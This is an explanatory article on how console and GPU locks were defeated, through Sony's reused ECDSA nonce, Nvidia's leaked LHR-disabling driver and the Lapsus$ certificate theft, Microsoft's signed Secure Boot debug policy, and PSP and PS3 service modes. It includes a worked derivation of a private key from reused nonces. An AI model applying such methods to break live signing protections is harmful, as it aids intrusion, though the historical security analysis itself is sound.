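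### PlayStation 3: how Sony's signatures revealed its keys

The console hacking group fail0verflow described Sony's error at a conference in Berlin in December 2010. The PlayStation 3 had been on sale for four years, longer than any comparable console had lasted before being hacked. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010) attributes this partly to motive, because Sony had originally let owners install Linux and serious attacks followed about a year after it released a model without that option.

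Sony used the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a sound and widely used method based on points on a mathematical curve. These points can be added together, and adding m copies of an agreed point G gives the point mG. This is easy to compute, but on a full-size curve nobody can feasibly work out m from mG. The multiples of G repeat after every N additions, so all the arithmetic below is modulo N, which means that only the remainder after division by N counts.

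The signer has a private key, k. To sign a piece of software with hash e, the signer picks a new secret random number m and calculates two numbers, which together form the signature:

- R is the horizontal coordinate of the point mG.
- S = (e + kR) / m

Anyone can see R and S and compute e from the software. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and m, and many pairs of values satisfy it. A second signature adds another equation, but if the signer picks a new m, it also adds another unknown, so an outsider still cannot solve for the unknowns.

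Sony used the same m again. This was easy to spot because R depends only on m, so the signatures had the same R. The outsider then has two equations and only two unknowns:

- S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m
- S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the private key, because kR is the same in both. What remains is S₁ − S₂ = (e₁ − e₂) / m, and rearranging it gives the supposedly secret number:

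m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂)

Putting m back into the first equation gives the private key:

k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R

A small curve is enough to try this out. On the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, starting from the point (5, 1), the steps repeat after N = 19. Suppose that the signer's private key is k = 7 and that the signer uses m = 5 twice. Five steps lead to the point (9, 16), so R = 9 both times. For two programs with hashes 4 and 14, the signatures are:

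| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Hash (e) | 4 | 14 |
| R | 9 | 9 |
| S | 2 | 4 |

The first S is (4 + 7 × 9) / 5 = 67 / 5. Dividing 67 by 19 leaves a remainder of 10, so S is 10 / 5 = 2. For the second program, the sum is 14 + 63 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 19. S is therefore 4, because 5 × 4 = 20 also leaves a remainder of 1.

An outsider who sees only the table calculates m = (4 − 14) / (2 − 4) = −10 / −2 = 5. The private key is then (5 × 2 − 4) / 9 = 6 / 9. Modulo 19, this is the number that, when multiplied by 9 and divided by 19, leaves a remainder of 6. The private key is therefore 7, since 9 × 7 = 63 = 3 × 19 + 6. The steps are the same with full-size numbers, and a computer completes them almost at once.

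Schneier (2011), in *Sony PS3 Security Broken*, blamed too little attention to the random number generator. A reply in a newsgroup discussion that Grieu (2011) began quotes an observation that each loader's key seemed to have its own fixed number, with no pattern among the numbers. This suggests a simpler mistake than using a poor generator. Someone at Sony may have generated a number once for each key and stored it as if it were part of the key.

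### From the keys to the console

Sony encrypted the part of each program file that contains the signature, so the hackers needed the decryption keys before they could read two signatures and start calculating. They got the keys through a bug in the loaders, the small programs that decrypt and check each stage of the console's software. A loader copied a list of revoked software into its protected memory and took the length from the list itself, so an overlong list could overwrite the loader's own code.

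Exploiting that bug was a technical attack, and bushing and colleagues already considered the secure boot sequence broken on every console sold before they turned to the signatures. But software that depends on a bug has to exploit it again on each console, and the maker may find a way to block it, whereas software signed with Sony's private keys does not need a bug.

Sony had few remedies, as the group's list of the console's software stages shows. Sony could not change two early stages, the boot loader and the program that starts the other loaders. It could update five others, including the hypervisor that supervises the operating system, but had not provided a way to revoke their old versions. It could both update and revoke only the later stages, such as the operating system's kernel and the games. GamesIndustry.biz reported that the hack would let people write custom firmware and that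 Sony would find it almost impossible to fix.

George Hotz, another hacker, soon published the private key for the permanent program that starts the loaders. Sony sued him and later settled, which stopped his work on the console, but the key remained public. Even so, Sony kept some control through new firmware. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* in 2012, the company had coped relatively well until the keys for another stage, LV0, came out.

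It is easy to argue that this was a technical attack. No insider or partner released anything, the hackers had to break the loaders to reach the signatures, and a tool's failure to pick a new random number is an ordinary programming bug rather than a vendor error.

Sony made this mistake in its own signing process each time it signed a release. The console's signature check worked correctly, and ECDSA is secure if the signer follows the instructions. Each faulty signature went out to customers and, combined with another, revealed the key. This borderline case is closer to a vendor error than AMD's is, because Sony published its private keys, though in a form that took some work to read. A stronger chip would not have kept the keys secret once the signatures were readable, and the fix had to be made in Sony's signing software. Signers can now calculate the number m from the private key and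 the message itself, so that different programs get different numbers even if the random number generator fails.

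## How Nvidia's own driver switched off its mining limit

In March 2021, Nvidia signed a driver that turned off the mining limit on its new graphics card, the GeForce RTX 3060, so nobody had to steal or calculate the company's signing key. Nvidia gave the driver to developers and volunteer testers about two weeks after the card went on sale. The limit, later called Lite Hash Rate (LHR), stayed in Nvidia's drivers until October 2022. In that time, miners also got past it by technical means, and thieves published the source code of Nvidia's drivers.

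### Why Nvidia limited the card

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, known as miners, whose computers helped maintain its ledger. The computers guessed numbers and ran each guess through a hash function, and a miner earned money when the result met a target. A miner's income therefore depended on the hash rate, the number of guesses per second. Graphics cards are much better at this than ordinary processors, and a good one makes tens of millions of guesses per second, or tens of megahashes per second (MH/s).

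Smith and Cutress (2021) estimated in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* that a miner earned about $15 a day from one RTX 3090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card. Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, and few cards reached shops.

Nvidia announced its response on 18 February 2021. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that drivers for the RTX 3060, a $329 card due a week later, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its speed. Miners could instead buy a new line of mining processors without display outputs.

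Wuebbling presented the plan as a service to gamers, but Nvidia also had a commercial reason. After the previous mining boom, miners sold their used cards to gamers, which hurt Nvidia and its competitor AMD. A used card that can't drive a screen won't compete with new gaming cards. Smith and Cutress point out that a separate product line also let Nvidia charge miners whatever they would pay.

Nvidia did not limit the cards it had already sold. It had little choice, because miners could keep using the existing drivers, which had no limit.

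### The "secure handshake"

Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then gave PC Gamer a more careful statement, published in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that end users could not remove the limiter from the driver because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the BIOS (the firmware stored on the card). Bryan Del Rizzo, who ran public relations for GeForce, said the limiter was "not just a driver thing", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore the speed, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*. That was true in February, because every RTX 3060 driver released by then contained the limit.

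The handshake did provide some protection, because the card checked the signatures on its BIOS and driver and would reject a driver a miner had edited.

A chip can easily measure its own clock speed, so a maker can enforce a limit on that in hardware. Recognising mining means working out what a program is meant to do, which is much harder, as Billy Tallis pointed out in the discussion below Smith and Cutress's article. He compared Nvidia's task to building an antivirus engine into the driver. Wuebbling said only that the driver looked for specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm. The algorithm constantly reads from a dataset of several gigabytes in the card's memory, which probably made it easier to recognise than most programs.

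When the driver detected mining, it slowed the card down. TechPowerUp (2021) reported that the driver reduced the chip's clock speed, while Smith and Cutress thought Nvidia might instead be restricting the operations to half of the hardware.

Smith and Cutress also identified the weak point on the day of the announcement. If miners obtained one driver without the limit, they could use it on every RTX 3060 from then on. Smith and Cutress expected miners to make that driver by hacking one of Nvidia's.

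### Driver 470.05

The first reports that someone had beaten the limiter were wrong. According to Tyson (2021), some of the miners in those reports were mining not Ethereum but Ravencoin, a currency the limiter did not restrict. On 15 March, however, the Japanese site PC Watch reported that a beta driver, version 470.05, together with a special BIOS, restored full speed for Ethereum.

The German sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase soon found that the special BIOS was unnecessary. HardwareLuxx reached just over 35 MH/s with a modified BIOS and more than 41 MH/s after restoring the original, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed*.

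Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* contains the clearest test, because it compares the same card on two drivers. The card mined at just under 22 MH/s with the earlier driver and just under 42 MH/s with 470.05, with nothing else changed. Running the memory faster than normal and lowering the power limit raised the speed to 50.2 MH/s. Other outlets' figures for the restored speed range from about 41 to 50 MH/s, probably because only some testers tuned their cards.

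Legit Reviews calculated that at 50 MH/s the card would earn about $5.35 a day after electricity and pay for itself in 62 days. On the same assumptions, a card limited to 22 MH/s would need about five months. The limit had only made mining slower to pay off, and the new driver removed most of that delay.

Nvidia had released 470.05 the week before to developers and to Windows Insiders, people who sign up to test unfinished versions of Windows. It was an early build for a coming series of drivers, and its purpose was unrelated to mining. Its main attraction was that it let Linux programs running inside Windows use the graphics card for general computing.

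Nvidia confirmed that the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which removed the limiter in some configurations, and said it had taken the driver down. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) instead describes a driver that lacked the complete limiting code. Nvidia's version is more likely to be right, since the company could look at the source. If so, Nvidia's engineers had a way to switch the limiter off for their own work, and someone built a release with the switch still in it. Running a mining program once before the release, as Legit Reviews did afterwards, would have revealed the problem.

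The driver removed the limit only "in some configurations" because some of its other checks still worked. It checked the width of the card's connection to the motherboard and whether a monitor was attached. Large mining rigs fail both checks because they connect many cards to one motherboard through narrow riser cables, and none of the cards needs a monitor.

A home miner with one RTX 3060 and a monitor could therefore install the driver and start. Casas reported in *Nvidia Confirms The 470.05 Driver That Enabled 50 MH/s ETH Mining* that only a single card could run at full speed. PC Gamer's fuller account, *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter*, says several cards could do so if the motherboard had enough full-size slots and each card had a dummy plug that imitated a monitor. These requirements ruled out the usual large rigs. The driver also ran only on Windows, while most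 industrial miners used Linux. It helped people with one or a few cards much more than it helped the mining farms Nvidia was worried about.

### Why Nvidia could not take the driver back

Nvidia removed driver 470.05 from its website, but people had already copied it. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* that the copies were easy to find.

The copies were signed by Nvidia and had no expiry date, and Nvidia evidently had no way to revoke the driver on cards already sold. Microsoft had a similar problem in 2016 with a signed boot policy meant for testing. Nvidia could put a working limit into every later driver, but miners did not need those updates, which mostly improve games. Smith expected miners to be able to use 470.05 indefinitely.

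Many people apparently kept using driver 470.05. NBMiner, a mining program from the developer NebuTech, later gained a mode for getting around the limiter. According to NebuTech's *Releases*, one release turned this mode on by default for the original RTX 3060, except on Windows with driver 470.05. NebuTech probably wouldn't have made that exception if nobody still used the driver.

The episode also showed that Nvidia enforced the limit in the driver. Legit Reviews had changed only the driver, and the mining speed almost doubled. The chip and the BIOS, which also took part in the handshake, were unchanged, so neither could have been imposing the limit independently. They verified that the driver came from Nvidia, but the driver controlled how fast the card mined.

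Del Rizzo's statement was therefore accurate but easy to misread. The handshake involved the hardware and stopped outsiders from altering the driver. It could not protect against a driver that Nvidia had altered itself, so the limit was only as reliable as Nvidia's process for choosing which drivers to sign.

### Revised cards and required drivers

On 29 April 2021, Nvidia released driver 466.27, with an updated limiter, and announced that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would require it. Driver 466.27 was newer than the faulty 470.05 despite its lower number, because Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel. A card that rejected only drivers numbered below 466.27 would have accepted 470.05, so the new cards must have used some other marker to tell which drivers to reject.

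Nvidia didn't explain how the requirement worked. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, made an educated guess that Nvidia had burned one or two fuses in each new chip so that the chip would reject the old BIOS. The new BIOS would then reject old drivers, and the new driver would limit mining. Games consoles use similar rollback protection, and Nvidia had experience with it from supplying the chip for the Nintendo Switch.

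The fix applied only to cards that had not yet left the factory, so anyone with an early RTX 3060 could keep using driver 470.05. Nvidia told Smith that the revised cards would have no special label, but the manufacturer Gigabyte listed its versions as Revision 2.0, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*. Miners could therefore tell which Gigabyte revision to look for.

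In May, Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, models that had launched without it. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the limited cards would start shipping late that month with "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the box, so that customers would know what they were buying. The RTX 3080 Ti and 3070 Ti had the limit from the start.

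The limiter eventually had three versions, though the boxes gave no version number. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* lists them: the original on the first RTX 3060 cards, LHRv2 on the cards from summer 2021, and LHRv3 on two 2022 models, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080.

### The partial bypasses of 2021

After about three months, miners recovered part of the speed lost on the new cards. De Maesschalck (2021), in *NBMiner squeezes 70 percent ETH performance out of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30*, reported on 16 August that a new version of NBMiner got around some of the restriction on the RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti and 3060. This was a technical attack because it involved no leaked material and no new mistake by Nvidia.

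NebuTech's release notes, *NBMiner v39.0*, explain how to use the feature but not how it works. Users chose what percentage of full speed to aim for, with a default of 68% and a practical maximum of about 70%. A higher target increased the risk that the card would detect mining and lock itself to a much lower speed. This suggests that the program kept its activity just below the level that triggered the detector. For an RTX 3060 capable of 50 MH/s, 68% means about 34 MH/s, compared with about 25 MH/s under the limiter.

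By the end of October, NebuTech had raised the default to 74% in *NBMiner v39.6*. Other miners worked around the limiter by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time. The limiter slowed only the Ethereum mining, and the second currency used the capacity this freed.

It is hard to say whether the limiter kept many cards away from miners. HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool?* compares Nvidia's quarterly revenue from gaming products, $3.42 billion, with only $24 million from its mining processors, and suggests that the limiter did little to deter miners. The comparison is weak because miners had other reasons to avoid the mining processors. According to Smith and Cutress's figures, these used more electricity per hash than Nvidia's recent gaming cards, and gamers would never buy them second-hand.

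### The unlocker that was malware

In February 2022, a GitHub user called "Sergey" advertised an "LHR v2 Unlocker", claiming it would restore full mining speed on any card of the then-current generation, including workstation models. The tool would supposedly modify the card's BIOS, and it needed a special driver that users had to download from private servers.

Both claims should have aroused suspicion, because the card checked the signatures on its BIOS and driver, and Sergey had no obvious way to sign either. Some people were suspicious at once, including a visitor to the project's page who, according to HotHardware, predicted that the tool would turn out to be fake.

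The tool appeared before its announced date of 26 February and unlocked nothing. PC Gamer's *That tool that was supposed to unlock the full hash rate* reports that it infected PowerShell, a part of Windows that runs scripts. TechSpot's *This GPU hash rate unlocker was just malware* (2022) reports that journalists were telling people not to download it by 23 February.

### The Lapsus$ breach

That same week, Nvidia acknowledged it was investigating an "incident". A group called Lapsus$ said it had spent about a week inside the company's network and taken a terabyte of data.

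The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) describes eight to ten known Lapsus$ members, some of them teenagers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil. The group was good at deceiving its targets' employees, and it used its public channel on the messaging service Telegram to recruit insiders at companies it wanted to attack. It did not rely on previously unknown software flaws. The Board also studied related groups, which often bought stolen passwords.

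Lapsus$ at first wanted money from Nvidia. It then demanded an update that would remove the mining limit from all 30-series cards, and threatened to publish a folder of hardware designs if Nvidia refused. In a message that the security company Sophos reproduced, the group said it had decided to help the "mining and gaming community". It later also demanded that Nvidia make much of its software open source. Nvidia did not remove the limit.

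Lapsus$ also offered to sell its own bypass, which CoinDesk's *Nvidia Hackers Are Selling Software to Bypass Ethereum Hashrate Limiter* (2022) describes as a customised driver. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked* reports that the group used the stolen source code to rebuild the driver without the limiter, sold it for $10 and then raised the price to $1 million. Sophos doubted whether the bypass existed and pointed out that selling it conflicted with the group's demand on Nvidia, because nobody would buy it if Nvidia gave in.

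The evidence is stronger for the theft than for the bypass. Lapsus$ published a large file that, according to SemiAnalysis, contained the source code for Nvidia's gaming, data-centre and AI chip drivers. It is less clear whether the file included every part of the limiter. Sims reported in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that the group was still threatening to leak the limiter's algorithm after posting some of the data.

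Anyone who rebuilt the driver would still have needed to sign it. The stolen data included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers and programs. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them in some circumstances. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows applies its stricter rules for expired certificates only to those issued after 29 July 2015. Windows could therefore have accepted a modified driver signed with the stolen certificates. It is unclear from reports of the breach whether the card would have accepted it too.

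Criminals used the certificates to sign malware, and within days researchers found them on backdoors and password-stealing tools. Microsoft could have revoked the certificates, but Endicott explains in *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* that this would also have caused problems for some genuine Nvidia drivers. Expired signing keys need as much protection as current ones if devices still trust old signatures.

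### The full unlock of May 2022

On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program could restore full mining speed on LHR cards, as The Block reported in *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022). The first version needed no configuration, but it ran only on Windows, worked only for Ethereum's algorithm and did not support the two models with LHRv3.

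Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, gives NiceHash's own figures, which include about 50 MH/s for the RTX 3060, 60 MH/s for the 3060 Ti and 3070, 98 MH/s for the 10 GB RTX 3080 and 120 MH/s for the 3080 Ti. These results came from carefully tuned cards, but they are believable because Smith and Cutress had listed the same speeds for the RTX 3080 and 3060 Ti in February 2021, before Nvidia limited either model.

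NBMiner added a full unlock for Windows and Linux at almost the same time, and another mining company, Kryptex, soon announced one. Later in May, both NBMiner and NiceHash recovered 90% of the hash rate on the LHRv3 cards, or about 30 MH/s on the RTX 3050 and 104 MH/s on the 12 GB RTX 3080.

Within three weeks, Nvidia released driver 512.95, which blocked the new unlock and cut an RTX 3060 that could reach 46 MH/s to 25 MH/s, according to Murtaza (2022), in *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter*. On 25 May, Kryptex posted a notice to its customers titled *Do not update your Nvidia driver* (2022). Anyone who had already updated could go back to an older version. This time the older drivers contained an exploitable weakness instead of a switched-off limiter, but as in March 2021, Nvidia had a corrected driver and no way to make owners use it.

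The unlock came too late to matter much, because the price of Ethereum was falling and graphics cards were returning to their normal prices. On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and about a month later Nvidia removed the limiter in driver 522.25.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the change on an RTX 3080 Ti, using Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. The card mined at 75 MH/s with an older driver and more than 103 MH/s with the new one. TechSpot had described the limits as enforced in firmware, and Lapsus$ had demanded a firmware update to remove them, but a driver was enough, even on a card with the second version of the limiter. Nvidia had made it harder to use an old driver on the revised cards, but a signed driver could still lift the limit, so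 another release like 470.05 could have removed the limit on those cards too.

### Whether the breach helped the miners

The full unlock came about ten weeks after the Lapsus$ leak. For the nine months before that, miners could not get much beyond 70 or 75%. The sudden improvement fits the theory that someone learned how the limiter worked from the stolen source code.

Source code would have been unusually useful here because a detector, unlike a signature check, becomes easier to get around once someone knows exactly what it looks for. NBMiner's full unlock also needed administrator rights, and NebuTech had at first verified it only on particular driver versions. Both facts suggest that the unlock interfered with the driver itself, which would be easier with the driver's source code.

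The teams released their unlockers almost simultaneously, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* raised the possibility that they were in contact or that Nvidia had helped them. They could also have all read the same leaked file, or rivals could have taken the first unlocker apart and copied its method.

Other evidence suggests that the full unlock did not come from the breach. Miners had already built and improved a partial bypass before the breach, and Mann describes the full unlock as the result of months of effort. The miners' programs also worked with Nvidia's official drivers, whereas Lapsus$ was offering a modified driver, so the miners were not simply reselling its product. The first full unlock did not cover LHRv3 cards, and HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* shows that Lapsus$ likewise advertised its bypass for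 "LHR V2". This overlap could suggest a link, but most LHR cards used the second version, so anyone would have started there.

It is still unclear whether the stolen code helped NiceHash. The company did not reveal its method, presumably to keep Nvidia from blocking it, and the timing could be a coincidence. If the code did help, it probably sped up the work, because the developers had been making progress without it.

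### The defeats side by side

The last column gives the part that a leak or vendor error played in each case.

| Date | Route | Cards affected | Speed recovered | Role of leak or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Vendor error: Nvidia released driver 470.05 | Original RTX 3060 | From about 22 to 42 MH/s, or 50 MH/s with tuning; mainly for one card per PC | Sole |
| August 2021 | Technical attack: NBMiner's partial bypass | RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 with LHR | About 70% of full speed, with a default of 74% by October | None |
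| February 2022 | Leak: bypass that Lapsus$ said it built from stolen source code | Advertised for LHRv2 cards | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Early May 2022 | Technical attack: full unlock by NiceHash and NBMiner | LHR cards except the RTX 3050 and 12 GB RTX 3080 | 100%, for example about 50 MH/s on the RTX 3060 and 98 MH/s on the 10 GB RTX 3080 | Unproven, probably accelerating if any |
| Later in May 2022 | Technical attack: extension of the unlock to LHRv3 | RTX 3050 and 12 GB RTX 3080 | 90%, or about 30 and 104 MH/s | Unproven, probably accelerating if any |

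## Debug policies, service modes and faulty updates that the lock accepts

Driver 470.05 disabled Nvidia's mining limit because Nvidia had signed a build containing the switch its engineers used to turn the limit off. Other manufacturers have given their engineers and repair centres a signed file or a tool that relaxes the checks on an ordinary retail device.

When such a file or tool leaks, the lock accepts it, as designed. A signature shows who approved a file but not who is using it, so a stranger's copy works as well as the engineer's original. To limit the exception to one device, the maker has to write that condition into the file, and the device has to check it.

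### Microsoft's signed debugging policy

Unlike most PC owners, people with a Windows phone, Microsoft's HoloLens headset or a Windows RT tablet (which ran a version of Windows for the ARM processors common in phones) could not switch Secure Boot off. Secure Boot was a hardware lock on these devices because they would start only an operating system that Microsoft had signed.

Microsoft's engineers still needed a way around the lock. Two researchers known as my123 and slipstream worked out how the engineers got around it, and slipstream (2016) published the explanation. A Secure Boot policy is a small signed file that the boot manager, the program that starts Windows, reads very early. The policy can change which settings the boot manager allows. If the device has no valid policy, the boot manager uses a built-in default that forbids test signing, a developers' setting under which Windows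 accepts software that Microsoft has not signed.

Microsoft signed policies that permitted test signing for development and refurbishment, and intended each one for a single device. Each policy contained an ID derived from a random number generated on that device, and the boot manager rejected any policy whose ID did not match. slipstream had several of these policies, which differed only in their IDs and signatures.

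Microsoft made the mistake while developing version 1607 of Windows 10, which introduced "supplemental" policies. These were only meant to add settings to a base policy already on the device, so they contained no device ID and none of the usual restrictions. The new boot manager was supposed to merge them in only under certain conditions.

Older boot managers had no code for supplemental policies. When given one, they checked its signature, which was valid, found no device ID to compare and loaded the file as a complete policy. It replaced the default policy and so removed the rule against test signing. The owner could then turn on test signing for the boot manager, which would start a program the owner had signed.

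slipstream published the explanation in August 2016, a few months after the FBI had gone to court to make Apple write software that would bypass the protections on a terrorist's iPhone. In that debate, a "golden key" meant a way in that only the authorities could use. slipstream addressed the FBI directly, arguing that Microsoft had built such a system and then lost control of it. The phrase stuck, and headlines such as Threatpost's *Microsoft Mistakenly Leaks Secure Boot Key* turned it into a leaked key. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Accidentally Leaks Key to Windows Backdoor* (2016) did the same, and a reader, Steinar H. Gunderson, objected that no key had really leaked. He was right. Microsoft's private key stayed secret, and what got out was a permission that Microsoft had signed without naming a device.

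It is not clear how the policy got out. Threatpost wrote that Microsoft had inadvertently published it, while slipstream says only that my123 found the first such policies in March or April. Either way, a vendor error was the sole cause of the lock's defeat. Recognising what the policy did took skilled analysis, but after that an owner only had to install it.

### Why two patches did not withdraw the policy

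According to slipstream, Microsoft first replied that it would not fix the problem. It later paid the researchers a reward and released a patch in July 2016 that put most of the policies on a revocation list.

The list omitted some policies, and the boot manager applied it only after loading a policy. Boot managers from earlier versions of Windows did not check policies against the list. Version 1607 also added a check that blocked all supplemental policies, but an owner could replace the new boot manager with an older one, which still had a valid Microsoft signature. Tom's Hardware's *'Secure Boot'-Enabled Windows Devices May Be Permanently Vulnerable* (2016) described this as relatively easy for anyone with physical access.

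To withdraw one policy, Microsoft therefore had to block every signed boot manager that would still accept it. Its August patch added dozens of hashes to Secure Boot's deny list to do this. slipstream checked several boot managers against the new entries and found no match, though possibly using the wrong hash. slipstream also argued that a complete list was impossible in practice, because blocking every old boot manager would break installation discs, recovery partitions and backups.

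Ten years later, Microsoft still has trouble revoking files it has signed. Schneier on Security's *Long-Lived Vulnerability in Microsoft Secure Boot* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found eleven defective "shims", small signed programs that let Linux and various utilities start under Secure Boot. At least one dated from 2013. Microsoft had never revoked them, although people knew about their flaws, so Secure Boot had been easy to bypass for 13 of its 14 years. Exploiting a bug in a shim is a technical attack, but these attacks kept working only because Microsoft had not revoked the shims.

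A Microsoft spokesperson replied in 2016 that the technique "does not apply to desktop or enterprise PC systems", that it required physical access and administrator rights on ARM and RT devices, and that it did not compromise encryption. slipstream had claimed that the policy could disable Secure Boot everywhere. Amol Sarwate of the security company Qualys sided with Microsoft in Redmondmag's *Microsoft Denies Windows PC Secure Boot Compromise*. He thought that only Windows RT tablets and phones were affected, although Qualys had not yet tested the patches.

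The narrower scope is probably correct, and it would reassure a company with a thousand office PCs. But even within that scope, the hardware lock failed. The affected devices were the ones whose owners had no other way to switch Secure Boot off, and owners have physical access to their devices.

### How a battery opened the PSP

Sony's PlayStation Portable (PSP), a handheld console, normally starts from its internal memory. If a failed update damages the software there, the console can't start. Sony therefore built in a service mode that lets technicians start it from a removable Memory Stick.

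On the first two models, the PSP-1000 and PSP-2000, the battery's serial number triggered this mode, according to playstationdev.wiki's *JigKick Battery*. If the console read one reserved number, it looked for start-up code on the Memory Stick. The number was the same for every console, and the console did not check that the battery came from Sony. ConsoleMods Wiki's *PSP:JigKick Battery* notes that even a battery with its memory chip disconnected would appear to have that number.

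In service mode, the console's permanent start-up code still checked the signature of the code on the Memory Stick, as it did with Sony's own service software. A hacker group called the Prometheus Project used a technical attack to get its own code past this check. playstationdev.wiki's *Pandora* describes a brute-force search that a slight flaw in the console's encryption hardware made practical, while *A look at the TA-88v3 IPL Hash* (2011) calls it a timing attack. The descriptions are compatible, since the time a device takes to reject a guess can narrow the search.

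The group released the result on 22 August 2007 as Pandora's Battery, a converted battery with a matching Memory Stick. Together they could install firmware 1.50, an early version that easily ran unofficial software, on any PSP-1000, whatever version it had before.

### Did a Sony repair kit leak?

The developers say in their announcement that they had no access to Sony's official hardware or software. They credit thirteen people and describe years of work on the service mode, the battery and the forged start-up code. Hoagie_one (2007), in *All PSP's can now be downgraded and unbricked*, copied the text to a forum for arcade-machine builders the next day, and XtremePS3 (2007) published much of it on the same date.

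In another account, from the hobby page *Origin of the Pandora Battery*, a Sony technician reportedly left a service battery behind after a repair around 2007, and hackers copied what they found in it.

The developers' version is more likely, though nobody has proved it. They had a motive to deny using Sony's property, and their announcement also stresses that the release contains no material under Sony's copyright. But the announcement dates from the time and comes from the people who did the work, while the hobby page is undated and cites nobody. A battery that turned up around 2007 also fits badly with years of research. Copies of Sony's service software did circulate at some point, because ConsoleMods Wiki reports that the software works on a late PSP-2000 that rejects the forged code, and the technician story may have grown out of that.

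Even if the story is true, a stray battery would have revealed only the serial number, not how to forge start-up code. The leak would at most have helped make the attack possible.

The tool did leak later, but from the hackers. Their announcement says that it got out before they were ready, through either a member or a break-in, and that sellers were charging huge prices for it. The group had wanted to wait at least until the slimmer PSP-2000 was on sale, presumably so that Sony could not fix the new model in time, but it gave the tool away early to undercut the sellers. Because the leak did not come from Sony or its partners, it doesn't count as a case of a lock defeated by a leak or vendor error. Still, a group of thirteen with every reason to keep the tool secret failed to do so, and a repair network employs many more people who could leak one.

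Companies began selling ready-made batteries anyway. ecoustics' *Gogamestuff Announced Pandoras Battery Mass Production* (2008) contains a Hong Kong company's wholesale offer.

### Sony's repairs to the PSP

Sony could not alter the permanent start-up code in consoles it had already sold, so every fix came in new hardware. According to playstationdev.wiki, Sony first stopped newer consoles from rewriting a battery's serial number, then made batteries that could not be rewritten. Neither change affected batteries that people had already converted. In mid-2008, reports appeared of PSP-2000s with a revised chip that rejected the forged code.

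In the PSP-3000, Sony made the reserved serial number trigger a new cryptographic challenge that an ordinary battery couldn't answer. After the accessory maker Datel advertised a service battery for this model, Sony made the challenge harder in later units, and Datel never released its product.

The challenge lasted more than a decade. In January 2021 a developer known as khubik published instructions for connecting a PSP to a PC running Baryon Sweeper, a program that imitates Sony's battery. *PSP Release* (2021) introduced the program as a revival of Pandora's Battery for the models Sony had fixed. By August 2023, service mode was available on every PSP model, but Sony had long stopped making the console, so the challenge had mostly served its purpose. playstationdev.wiki describes the keys for later models as "dumped", which suggests that people extracted them from devices rather than getting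 them from Sony.

### The PlayStation 3 service dongle

Sony gave its PlayStation 3 technicians a USB dongle. The console sent the dongle a challenge, and the dongle responded with a key tied to its ID number. If the response was correct, the console entered a service mode that let the technician install firmware, including older versions.

PSJailbreak, a USB device that appeared in August 2010, was a technical attack, although people often confuse it with this tool, and commenters on Hackaday (2010) were sure that it was a clone of Sony's stick. phire's *PSJailbreak Exploit Payload Reverse Engineering* analyses it as an exploit. GamesIndustry.biz likewise reports that it relied on a flaw in the console's USB software, which Sony closed within weeks.

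The service mode became important because it could undo Sony's fix. Engadget's *PS Jailbreak gets support for PS3 versions 3.42 and 3.5* reported the PSJailbreak team's announcement in autumn 2010 that it could return consoles from firmware 3.42 and 3.50 to an older version. The exploit worked again on the older version, but the newest games did not. By mid-November, Softpedia (2010) was covering a downgrading device, and free versions for cheap circuit boards appeared within weeks.

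Some of Sony's material had evidently leaked by then. abgx360 (2010), a blog that collected console-hacking news, reported on 1 December that a hacker called graf_chokolo had decrypted a diagnostic program from Sony's service kit. The downgrading method used a program of the same name. Outsiders could not yet sign PlayStation 3 software, so that program had probably come from Sony or a repair centre, in which case the leak made the method possible.

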